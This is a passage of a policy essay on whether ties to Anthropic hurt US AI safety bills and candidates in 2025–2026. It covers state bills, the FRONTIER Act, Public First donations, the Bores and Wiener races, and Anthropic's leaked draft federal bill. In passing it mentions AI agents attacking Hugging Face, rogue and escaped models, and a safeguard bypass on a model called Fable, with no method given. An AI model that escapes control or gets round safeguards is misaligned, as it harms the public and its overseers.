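The bill's critics in the press mostly criticized the nonprofits. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on 14 January, shortly before he introduced the bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, also commissioned favorable polls, and the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. The article traced Encode's money to left-leaning foundations and noted that some of its staff list their pronouns online, but it didn't mention Anthropic. The donation was a weakness for the bill because voters could fairly question its timing, but Encode would have had that problem without Anthropic.

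Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a fiercely partisan article, argued that HB 286 copied a law Anthropic had supported and therefore served the company's "competitive and regulatory interests". But the article appeared after the legislative session ended, so it can't have lost the bill any votes.

The White House also intervened against bills in other Republican states. Axios and The Daily Signal covered most of these cases, which help distinguish dislike of Anthropic from dislike of state regulation.

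| Bill | Main subject as introduced | What the White House did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Safety and child-protection plans at frontier developers | Sent a memo and urged the sponsor to drop it | No final vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Risk management and transparency at AI developers | Asked for changes | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Safety transparency and child protection at AI companies | Asked for changes by phone | Narrowed to chatbots |
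| Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Limits on AI, including protections for minors | Contacted the House speaker | Passed the Senate; speaker refused a House vote |
| Joe Nicola's Missouri bill | Liability for harm, AI personhood and deepfakes | Told the sponsor it was too broad | Sponsor still redrafting in April |

The Florida and Missouri bills met the same resistance, although they weren't attempts to copy SB 53. In Missouri, Nicola said two fellow Republicans had stalled his bill because they feared the state would lose almost $90 million in federal broadband money under Trump's order.

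Tennessee comes a little closer to showing that the accusation had influence. On 7 April the sponsor, Ken Yager, told fellow senators that he had amended the bill "at the suggestion of the White House" and that it "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer". The parts that had made his bill look like California's were now an embarrassment. But opponents criticized those parts without bringing up Anthropic. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, called the bill vague and unworkable and warned of a growing patchwork.

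Sacks's praise for Hochul makes it less likely that the White House singled out frontier rules because he associated them with Anthropic, though the Utah memo is too short to rule that out. Hochul had weakened a stricter bill, while Fiefia wanted a new law in a state with no such rules for frontier developers. An official who simply wanted less state regulation would have welcomed the New York changes and fought the Utah bill.

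### Illinois SB 315

Anthropic publicly backed SB 315 in Illinois, and the bill became law. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Latham & Watkins (2026) reported penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

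The trade groups that opposed the bill objected to its contents. A representative of TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, told a committee on 20 May that the bill would force private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Springfield Business Journal reported. Legislators kept the audits in the bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. All five votes against it came from Republicans, according to Capitol News Illinois.

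After Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, the Illinois Senate Democrats published a press release for its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen. It quotes Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, saying that the company was "proud to have been the first AI lab to support this bill". Including the quote suggests that Edly-Allen did not consider Anthropic's support an embarrassment, although the bill was already law and the quote could no longer endanger its passage.

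Illinois is an easy state in which to win support for a bill backed by a company on bad terms with the Trump administration, because the governor and the bill's Senate sponsor are Democrats, who have little to lose by angering Sacks. OpenAI also supported SB 315, which made the bill hard to portray as Anthropic's project. The bill won the vote despite its closeness to Anthropic, but a Republican legislature might have reacted differently.

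### The FRONTIER Act

The main bipartisan effort in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, joined by Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The draft would have required transparency and audits from frontier developers and preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, it would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, a legal basis and $300 million.

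Obernolte and Trahan defended the draft in a joint article, summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They argued for more uniform rules and wrote that AI policy could last only "if it's written by both parties". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all found things to oppose. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, wrote that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption.

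Anthropic was closer to the critics on this point. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that six days after the draft came out, the company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. An opponent could have attacked the draft's audits as something Anthropic liked, but Anthropic would accept the draft's most contested provision only with conditions.

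The effort kept all its original sponsors between June and July. On 23 July the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the larger draft. The act would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

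The bill's Republican sponsors did not avoid Anthropic either. Obernolte and Franklin signed a bipartisan letter, which the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published, asking the commerce secretary to explain federal restrictions on the company. The government had imposed them after Amazon reported a possible way around the safeguards on Fable, an Anthropic model. Representatives who feared association with Anthropic could easily have declined to sign, although requesting an explanation is not an endorsement.

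In August, the pressure on the FRONTIER Act was to make it stronger. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that he was pushing for a committee session in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Because the FRONTIER Act had no floor vote, nobody can say whether closeness to Anthropic would have lost it votes.

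### Whether an endorsement can help

A lab's endorsement may help a bill. Legislators often can't tell whether a technical rule is workable, and a company that would have to follow the rule knows more than they do. If that company accepts the rule, warnings that it will cripple the industry become less convincing. Hashim made this argument about SB 315 in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, taking support from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that neither expected compliance to be burdensome.

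Anthropic's endorsement is less useful alone because a skeptic could suspect the company of backing a rule mainly because it burdens rivals. OpenAI's support for SB 315 gives legislators evidence against that suspicion, since OpenAI would have had good reason to object if the audits had been a device to burden Anthropic's competitors.

In Massachusetts, OpenAI did object to the stricter bill that Anthropic backed in summer 2026. It asked legislators to consider annual audits like those in Illinois and warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A suspicious legislator would therefore have had better grounds to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture in Massachusetts than in Illinois, though Anthropic may simply have thought that safety required more.

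Model Republic pointed out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all said favorable things about SB 53, the model for Fiefia's bill in Utah. This didn't help him, because showing that companies can comply answers an objection about cost, and the White House didn't want states to write such laws at all. Companies may also prefer to endorse mild bills that are likely to pass anyway. SB 53 was already well advanced when Anthropic endorsed it, so its passage doesn't show that the endorsement was decisive.

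Anthropic's opposition may have mattered more. In August, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that an AI bill in the Senate Commerce Committee had stalled over objections from Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic. A critic could cite this as evidence of the company's power in Washington, though Cantwell was the committee's senior Democrat and her objections alone might have stalled the bill.

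### Which party had to answer for its bills

The White House put Republican sponsors on the defensive more often than Democrats, and the Republicans had to defend their loyalty. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge; State Republicans Push Back* (2026) reports that they cited the exemptions in Trump's executive order. They called state efforts "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Democrats did not have to show that their bills were conservative, and Trahan's critics instead thought she was giving away too much to get a federal law.

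Wiener, a Democrat, was the sponsor who most clearly addressed the accusation against Anthropic itself, in October 2025. Fiefia, Yager and Nicola were responding to officials who objected to what their bills would do. Criticizing Anthropic would not have resolved those objections, and the White House had already told Fiefia that no amendment to his bill would.

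## Whether closeness to Anthropic hurt candidates and campaign groups

Later in October 2025, Bores and Wiener, who had written two of the best-known state bills on frontier AI, announced they were running for Congress. Legislators had mostly ignored Anthropic when they voted on such bills, but rival candidates had more reason to bring the company up, because they could gain votes by making a bill's author look untrustworthy without taking a position on the bill.

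Such an attack usually starts from a real connection, such as a donation, an endorsement or a funder that the candidate shares with a company. The opponent presents the candidate as the company's agent, but usually offers no evidence that the connection changed anything the candidate did. Donors look for politicians who already agree with them, so people who worry about AI would probably give money to a legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, whether or not money could sway him. Stronger evidence would be a change in his position after the money arrived, or a position that made sense only as a favor to the donor.

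Super PACs make it harder for candidates to escape attacks over their closeness to Anthropic. These groups spend money supporting a candidate without giving it to the campaign, so the candidate can't return it.

The connection to Anthropic can also be very loose. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* treats Anthropic's founders, board members, investors and employees, together with donors from effective altruism, as a single political machine. On that view, almost any safety group with a large donor counts as close to Anthropic.

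### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a new nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and works with both parties. The company said the money would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead. It listed four shared priorities: transparency about AI models, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The federal framework priority included opposing preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

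Anthropic also used the announcement to answer Sacks without naming him. It said these policies were not for its own benefit and that it wasn't trying to hold back smaller developers.

Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The public knows about the gift because Anthropic reported it. Axios (2026) reported that the nonprofit is tied to three super PACs that back candidates across the political spectrum. Reporters often call the whole network Public First.

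On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned such a limit, though a spokesman had described one in an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished.

The limit is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic's money could free up other donors' money for election advertisements. Brad Carson, who runs the network, said it had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic's first gift. If the network had wanted to spend $20 million of that on public education, it would have had $10 million left for elections. If Anthropic paid for the education instead, the network could have spent all $30 million on elections.

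How much the gift compromised Public First depends partly on how much the network needed the money. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The company's share was therefore at most a quarter, though the July gift could have raised it to about 40 percent if no one else gave in the meantime. A group can survive losing a donor that size, but its leaders would think hard before provoking it. Anthropic chose Public First because the two agreed, so only a dispute between them would test the network's independence.

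The gift also made it easier for critics to link Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, to Anthropic. They no longer had to rely on Dustin Moskovitz's investments, because they could now point to Carson himself. The gift didn't break the group's rule against corporate money, since it went to a separate organization.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had given $40 million to a group that defended state AI laws against preemption. The gift made it more believable that Anthropic was a major force behind those laws, a part of the accusation for which Sacks had little evidence in October 2025. It did not show that Anthropic was behind the earlier bills or that it wanted rules that harmed the public.

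### What the employees gave

Anthropic's limit on its corporate gifts didn't apply to its staff. Mission Local examined federal election filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that Amodei gave Public First $1 million in May 2026. Five of his employees gave it a combined $2.2 million. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at the company, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a different committee that supported Bores.

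Employees also gave directly to the two campaigns, where federal law limits each donor to $7,000. Mission Local's figures allow a comparison with OpenAI:

| Employer and candidate | Donors | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees to Bores | 45 | $254,000 | $5,600 |
| OpenAI employees to Bores | 16 | $86,000 | $5,400 |
| Anthropic employees to Wiener | 34 | $197,000 | $5,800 |
| OpenAI employees to Wiener | 17 | $93,000 | $5,500 |

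The donations from OpenAI employees weaken the claim that Anthropic was buying these candidates. Those employees had no business reason to help a competitor's preferred candidate, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign against Bores. An OpenAI staff member also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. The simplest explanation is that people who build AI and worry about it favor politicians who want to regulate it, and that more of these people work at Anthropic.

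Amodei's million dollars is harder to treat as a private matter because he speaks for Anthropic, and voters can hardly be expected to separate his money from the company's.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a Manhattan seat that the primary effectively decides. His reputation on AI safety attracted donations early. He raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently the fastest start by any House candidate, and Transformer suggested that wealthy supporters of AI safety might be part of the reason.

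It also made Bores a target before Anthropic gave anything. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls learning on 16 November 2025 that Leading the Future had named him its top enemy. Three weeks later, the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

The early advertisements were about immigration. Leading the Future's subsidiary Think Big called Bores a hypocrite because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts with the federal immigration agency ICE. The Verge Today reports that he sent a cease-and-desist letter saying he had left Palantir because he opposed its work for ICE. One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. In January, according to City & State (2026), Bores's campaign still regarded the attention as helpful and thanked the super PAC for its "partnership".

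Public First's Democratic arm entered Bores's congressional race a week after Anthropic's gift. It began with $450,000, when Bores's opponents had already spent $1.1 million (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Spending on his behalf then grew quickly, and his rivals began to use it against him.

At a televised debate on 4 June, Assemblymember Micah Lasher said Bores talked about the AI company that was trying to defeat him but left out Anthropic, which was trying to elect him. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*, reports that Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called the regulation Bores proposed "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control. Schlossberg, a Democrat who wanted stricter control of the industry,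 came close to alleging regulatory capture.

Think Big ran an advertisement claiming that Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. An advertisement supporting Bores similarly attacked the other side's donors, using a robotic voice that introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

Bores answered in the debate that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party", and City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026) reports that he dismissed the claims as MAGA talking points. This was a reasonable appeal to Democrats, but it didn't answer the charge. His rivals were right that groups with money from Anthropic and its executives were spending millions to support him.

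He gave a better reply in a statement quoted in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026): "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another." Donations to him from OpenAI employees support this, as does Carson's remark, a week before the vote, that Carson's side would "win either way" because Lasher was also very good on AI. A company that wanted a loyal agent in Congress would not have been content with his main rival, although Carson may also have been preparing for a loss.

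The super PAC Leading the Future made the charge most bluntly. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Brown and colleagues that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, and the super PAC maintained that Bores was the only candidate bought and paid for. Leading the Future was in a poor position to complain about industry money, since by the end of 2025 it had raised $125 million from donors who included Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman and his wife gave a total of $50 million to Leading the Future's network and a pro-Trump super PAC.

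Many reports called Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC, which raises the same difficulty as Amodei's donation. Anyone who holds Anthropic responsible for its chief executive's political giving should also hold OpenAI responsible for that of its president, Brockman. An OpenAI spokesman said the company and the super PAC were separate, according to Obsolete. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", Transformer reported.

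Bores had more AI money on his side than against him. Public First spent roughly $13 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million, compared with $8 million from Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had set up one of the pro-safety groups. Lasher had a $10 million contribution from his old boss, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

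Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. He had co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centers.

In the autumn Bores criticized Anthropic's draft federal bill, which suggests he was not acting as the company's agent. But the criticism is less telling because by then he no longer needed help with an election.

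### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener, who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat, had publicly defended Anthropic after Sacks's post, which made him an obvious target for the same attack. On 20 April Saikat Chakrabarti, a primary opponent to his left, wrote that the "AI lobby" was bankrolling Wiener because he had worked with it to weaken California's rules. "As his reward, he gets a huge super PAC," Chakrabarti added, according to New India Abroad.

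Sacks and Chakrabarti both described Wiener as the AI industry's partner, but Sacks thought his law, SB 53, was burdensome, while Chakrabarti thought it was "practically meaningless." Both could be right only if the law burdened startups and barely affected the large labs, but it exempts most startups.

Chakrabarti was right that legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine. But they did so to satisfy the bill's opponents, while the Anthropic-funded group that later helped Wiener wanted more rules for AI companies. By speaking of a single "AI lobby", Chakrabarti avoided saying which companies had asked for the cuts and which had funded the help for Wiener.

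Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that supported Wiener and spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti, according to Legis1. Larsen also gave to the super PAC. Gazetteer SF had to clarify one of its articles to explain that a PAC supporting Wiener, rather than Wiener himself, had taken the money. If journalists covering the race could miss that distinction, many voters probably did too.

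Chakrabarti did not advance to the November election, in which Wiener faced Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Chan, whom Pelosi endorsed, promised to take no corporate PAC money and told Mission Local she was "skeptical" about AI. The local news site 48 Hills (2026), which is hostile to Wiener, reported that he and his allies had five times as much money as Chan in the primary, and that the outside money supporting her came from labor unions.

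Wiener's campaign then gave critics a more direct link to Anthropic when it used Claude to build a parody chatbot of Chan. 48 Hills' *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) named the company in its headline and described the campaign as backed by "Big Tech including Anthropic". Anyone can use Claude, so the chatbot wasn't evidence of an alliance, but a reader who already suspected one could easily have seen it that way. Wiener's spokesman defended Wiener's record rather than his donors, telling Gazetteer SF that Wiener "wrote the landmark AI safety laws" and wouldn't be learning on the job.

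Anthropic was also only a small part of the argument about Wiener's money. San Franciscans who disliked rich donors could object to him without having heard of Public First. In May, The Intercept (2026) connected Wiener's opposition to two wealth taxes with the priorities of other donors to a super PAC supporting him.

Wiener led Chan by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent when she conceded on 4 November (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

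### What the results can show

The results for Bores and Wiener show little about the effect of Anthropic-linked money because their races were so different. Bores, who had more of that money behind him, lost a crowded primary in which he faced the retiring congressman's choice, who also had Bloomberg's $10 million. Wiener won a general election against one opponent with far less money, and he had a long legislative record on subjects other than AI.

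Blaming Bores's loss on Anthropic would require estimating how many votes he lost to the attack and how many he gained from the advertisements. Each new advertisement for Bores made him better known but also gave Lasher a larger spending total to criticize. The net effect could have been positive even though Bores lost.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had polled in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin is not neutral, since Encode had supported Bores's bill, but Izaguirre also thought the attacks seemed to help Bores. If so, attacks from one group of AI investors helped Bores more than support from another group may have hurt him.

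Lasher and Schlossberg, however, chose to use limited debate time to bring up Anthropic. Politicians generally repeat attacks they think work, so both campaigns probably saw Bores's link to the company as a weakness. It was particularly damaging because he was running as the man who stood up to Big Tech, and his rivals could use the donations to question the main reason to vote for him.

The attack did much less harm to the policy. Lasher could say Bores was too close to Anthropic and still support everything in the RAISE Act, and the seat went to another supporter of AI regulation. In Utah the same week, Doug Fiefia, whose bill the White House had stopped, won his state Senate race after criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. So safety legislation could win votes even when the people paying to promote it were unpopular.

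Carson had spent heavily but failed to elect the best-known champion of his cause, a defeat for Public First that he described to The Information as "tactical". The association with Anthropic may have hurt Public First's reputation, but it didn't drive donors away. The network raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and Anthropic doubled its own contribution four weeks after the primary.

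Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, suggested a less direct harm. He told Rogelberg that investors had created the super PAC Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation, and that none of this might have happened otherwise. If he is right, Anthropic's help also brought safety advocates a wealthy opponent. But the investors also had plenty of reason to oppose state AI laws that others had written, and they launched the super PAC in August 2025, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

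### What voters think of AI money

Polls show that Americans are wary of AI and want more regulation. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Neither result shows whether voters would punish a candidate for taking help from an AI company, or whether they would view Anthropic's money more favorably than Brockman's.

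Many voters may not have been following the dispute closely. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other, but it ranked only 29th. A voter would have to know how Anthropic differs from OpenAI to care that Anthropic in particular was helping Bores. Lasher dismissed both companies together and evidently saw no need to explain the difference.

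In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its political engagement could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence about voters. Representative Sam Liccardo, who has been steering technology money to fellow Democrats, keeps the contributions small because he thinks voters will mind them less than the sums billionaires give, The Information reported.

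## The break over Anthropic's draft federal bill in autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, a year and two days after Sacks's post, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was sharing the text with lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Four days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the frontier lab that promoted safety, "found itself on the defensive". This time its critics wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

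They could judge the draft against a proposal Anthropic had published in June. Its Advanced AI Framework, released with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a regime in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, evaluators could not block anything. Even in June, some observers were considering Anthropic's interests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate, since the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, preparing to go public and watching Congress negotiate over preemption.

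### What the draft contained

Stanciuc (2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

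The Commerce Department would be in charge, but it would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The draft barred every other agency and official from suspending one. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and examine the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names three of the laws the draft would have preempted: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic had publicly backed SB 53 and SB 315.

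### One model through the procedure

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model on a Wednesday.

1. The lab hires an evaluator, which has registered with Commerce and certified its own competence. The lab pays a fixed fee.
2. On Monday morning the evaluator finds that a patient user can get around the model's safeguards and obtain workable instructions for making and spreading a dangerous virus. If the evaluator considers the risk imminent, it has 72 hours to tell Commerce, so its report is due on Thursday morning.
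3. Commerce compares the finding with the conditions in the law. A bioweapon is on the list of causes, and an outbreak could easily kill more than 50 people. Imminence is harder to show, because nobody knows of anyone planning an attack.
4. Commerce petitions the court. It can't just hand over the evaluator's report and has to make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
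6. If the judge agrees with Commerce, an order stops the release or use of the model. If not, the model stays available, and no state court or legislature may suspend it on the same grounds.

The lab's Wednesday release comes a day before the evaluator's deadline. The terms Stanciuc and Hashim describe would not require the lab to wait.

Small changes to the example would end the case sooner. A model that helps hackers steal $900 million without hurting anyone falls below both thresholds. One that helps swindlers take $2 billion through ordinary investment fraud does enough damage, but fraud isn't on the list. If a lab were losing control of a model over a year or two, the cause and scale might qualify, but the risk might not count as imminent until very late.

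### What the critics objected to

Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director at LawAI, focused on the evaluators. Hashim quotes him predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July, also requires outside evaluators but sets standards for them, whereas Anthropic's draft had no licensing and let evaluators certify themselves. The draft's payment rule does not answer Bullock's worry, because a fixed fee stops a lab from paying extra for a pass, but an evaluator that finds many problems can still expect the lab to hire someone else the next year.

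Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it was under existing law. If he was right, a bill that appeared to create a power to block models would have reduced the government's overall power to do so, because it barred the states and other federal officials from acting and provided only one narrow route in their place.

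Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, objected that the draft could not adapt, because Commerce would never be able to set standards for evaluators or say what counted as a safe model. With the state laws gone as well, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found it indefensible for Anthropic in particular to propose a law that officials couldn't update, because Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

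Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. His comparison is convincing on evaluators and on blocking, but less so on preemption, where he conceded that the two bills are mostly alike. Both would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and both exempt child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft went further only in stopping states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Hashim also said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by including good provisions on how AI companies protect their systems, and ways of dealing with models that escape containment and with the risks of AI that does AI research. These improvements deserve more weight than he gave them, because escaped models and AI that does AI research are the dangers that alarm safety advocates most.

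He objected partly to the timing. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had proposed their text in June, when AI safety had much less political weight. After a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems, and with stronger state laws on the way, he thought advocates could ask for more. He also thought a weak bill from the best-known safety company might settle the matter too early.

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the harshest account of Anthropic's motives. In a line that Hashim quotes, he wrote that the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Alex Bores also criticized the draft publicly, even though groups with money from Anthropic and its executives had spent millions that spring trying to send him to Congress.

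### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered over the weekend. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply and argues with it paragraph by paragraph in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino began by explaining that federal policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had translated the ideas into legislative language and shown them to a few congressional offices. According to Cimino, the draft left out some of what the company wanted because certain ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, were still too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz replied that legislators will treat a bill circulated by a company as its request and bargain down from there. That seems right about Congress, since a legislator who wanted to go further than the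 draft would now have to explain why she was being stricter than Anthropic.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. But according to Hashim, Cimino acknowledged that its language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that did nothing to limit regulation by either the states or the federal government.

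He defended the general idea by citing the Atomic Energy Act and federal rules for high-risk medical devices, both of which override state law. Those examples help his critics because in both fields states lost authority to a regulator that could refuse permission in advance, which Commerce could not do under Anthropic's draft. A nuclear plant needs a federal license before it runs, and a high-risk device generally needs federal approval before anyone sells it.

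Cimino's second point was about blocking dangerous models. Anthropic wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court to stop one quickly, as officials can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but it also wanted safeguards against abuse of such a large power. Cimino accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", but did not say the draft had set it too high. He also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspensions by other officials unless that ban was narrower than it sounded.

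Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, where one can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that even under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has a chance to respond. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

Both men would involve a judge, so they disagree about whether to block the model while the judge decides. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision takes ten days, that a blocked model costs its developer and users $20 million a day, and that the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe in that time. Blocking it would cost $200 million, while leaving it available would carry an expected loss of $1 billion. On these figures, blocking first is better whenever the chance of catastrophe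 is above 0.2 percent.

This calculation holds only if officials are honest about the danger. An official who wants to punish a company can also block its model, and then the $200 million buys nothing. Anthropic had more reason than any other lab to worry about this. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk in a contract dispute, and the government had restricted it over Fable. Mowshowitz himself calls the Fable episode a terrible, improvised use of the blocking power, but he concluded that the country needs a formal mechanism with a quick route to court. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

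Third, Cimino said Anthropic had copied the draft's thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The copying matters because California uses the figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose, while the draft used them to decide when the government could step in. A high threshold in California's law reduces what companies must write about smaller disasters, but in the draft it would have kept the government from stepping in to prevent them. Mowshowitz called the old thresholds a compromise between worried people and industry rather than a principle. He argued that bargaining power had since shifted, partly because the attack on Hugging Face had given both sides a real case to reason from.

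Cimino's fourth heading was the law's lack of room for updates. According to Hashim, he suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the remaining problems.

### The November statement

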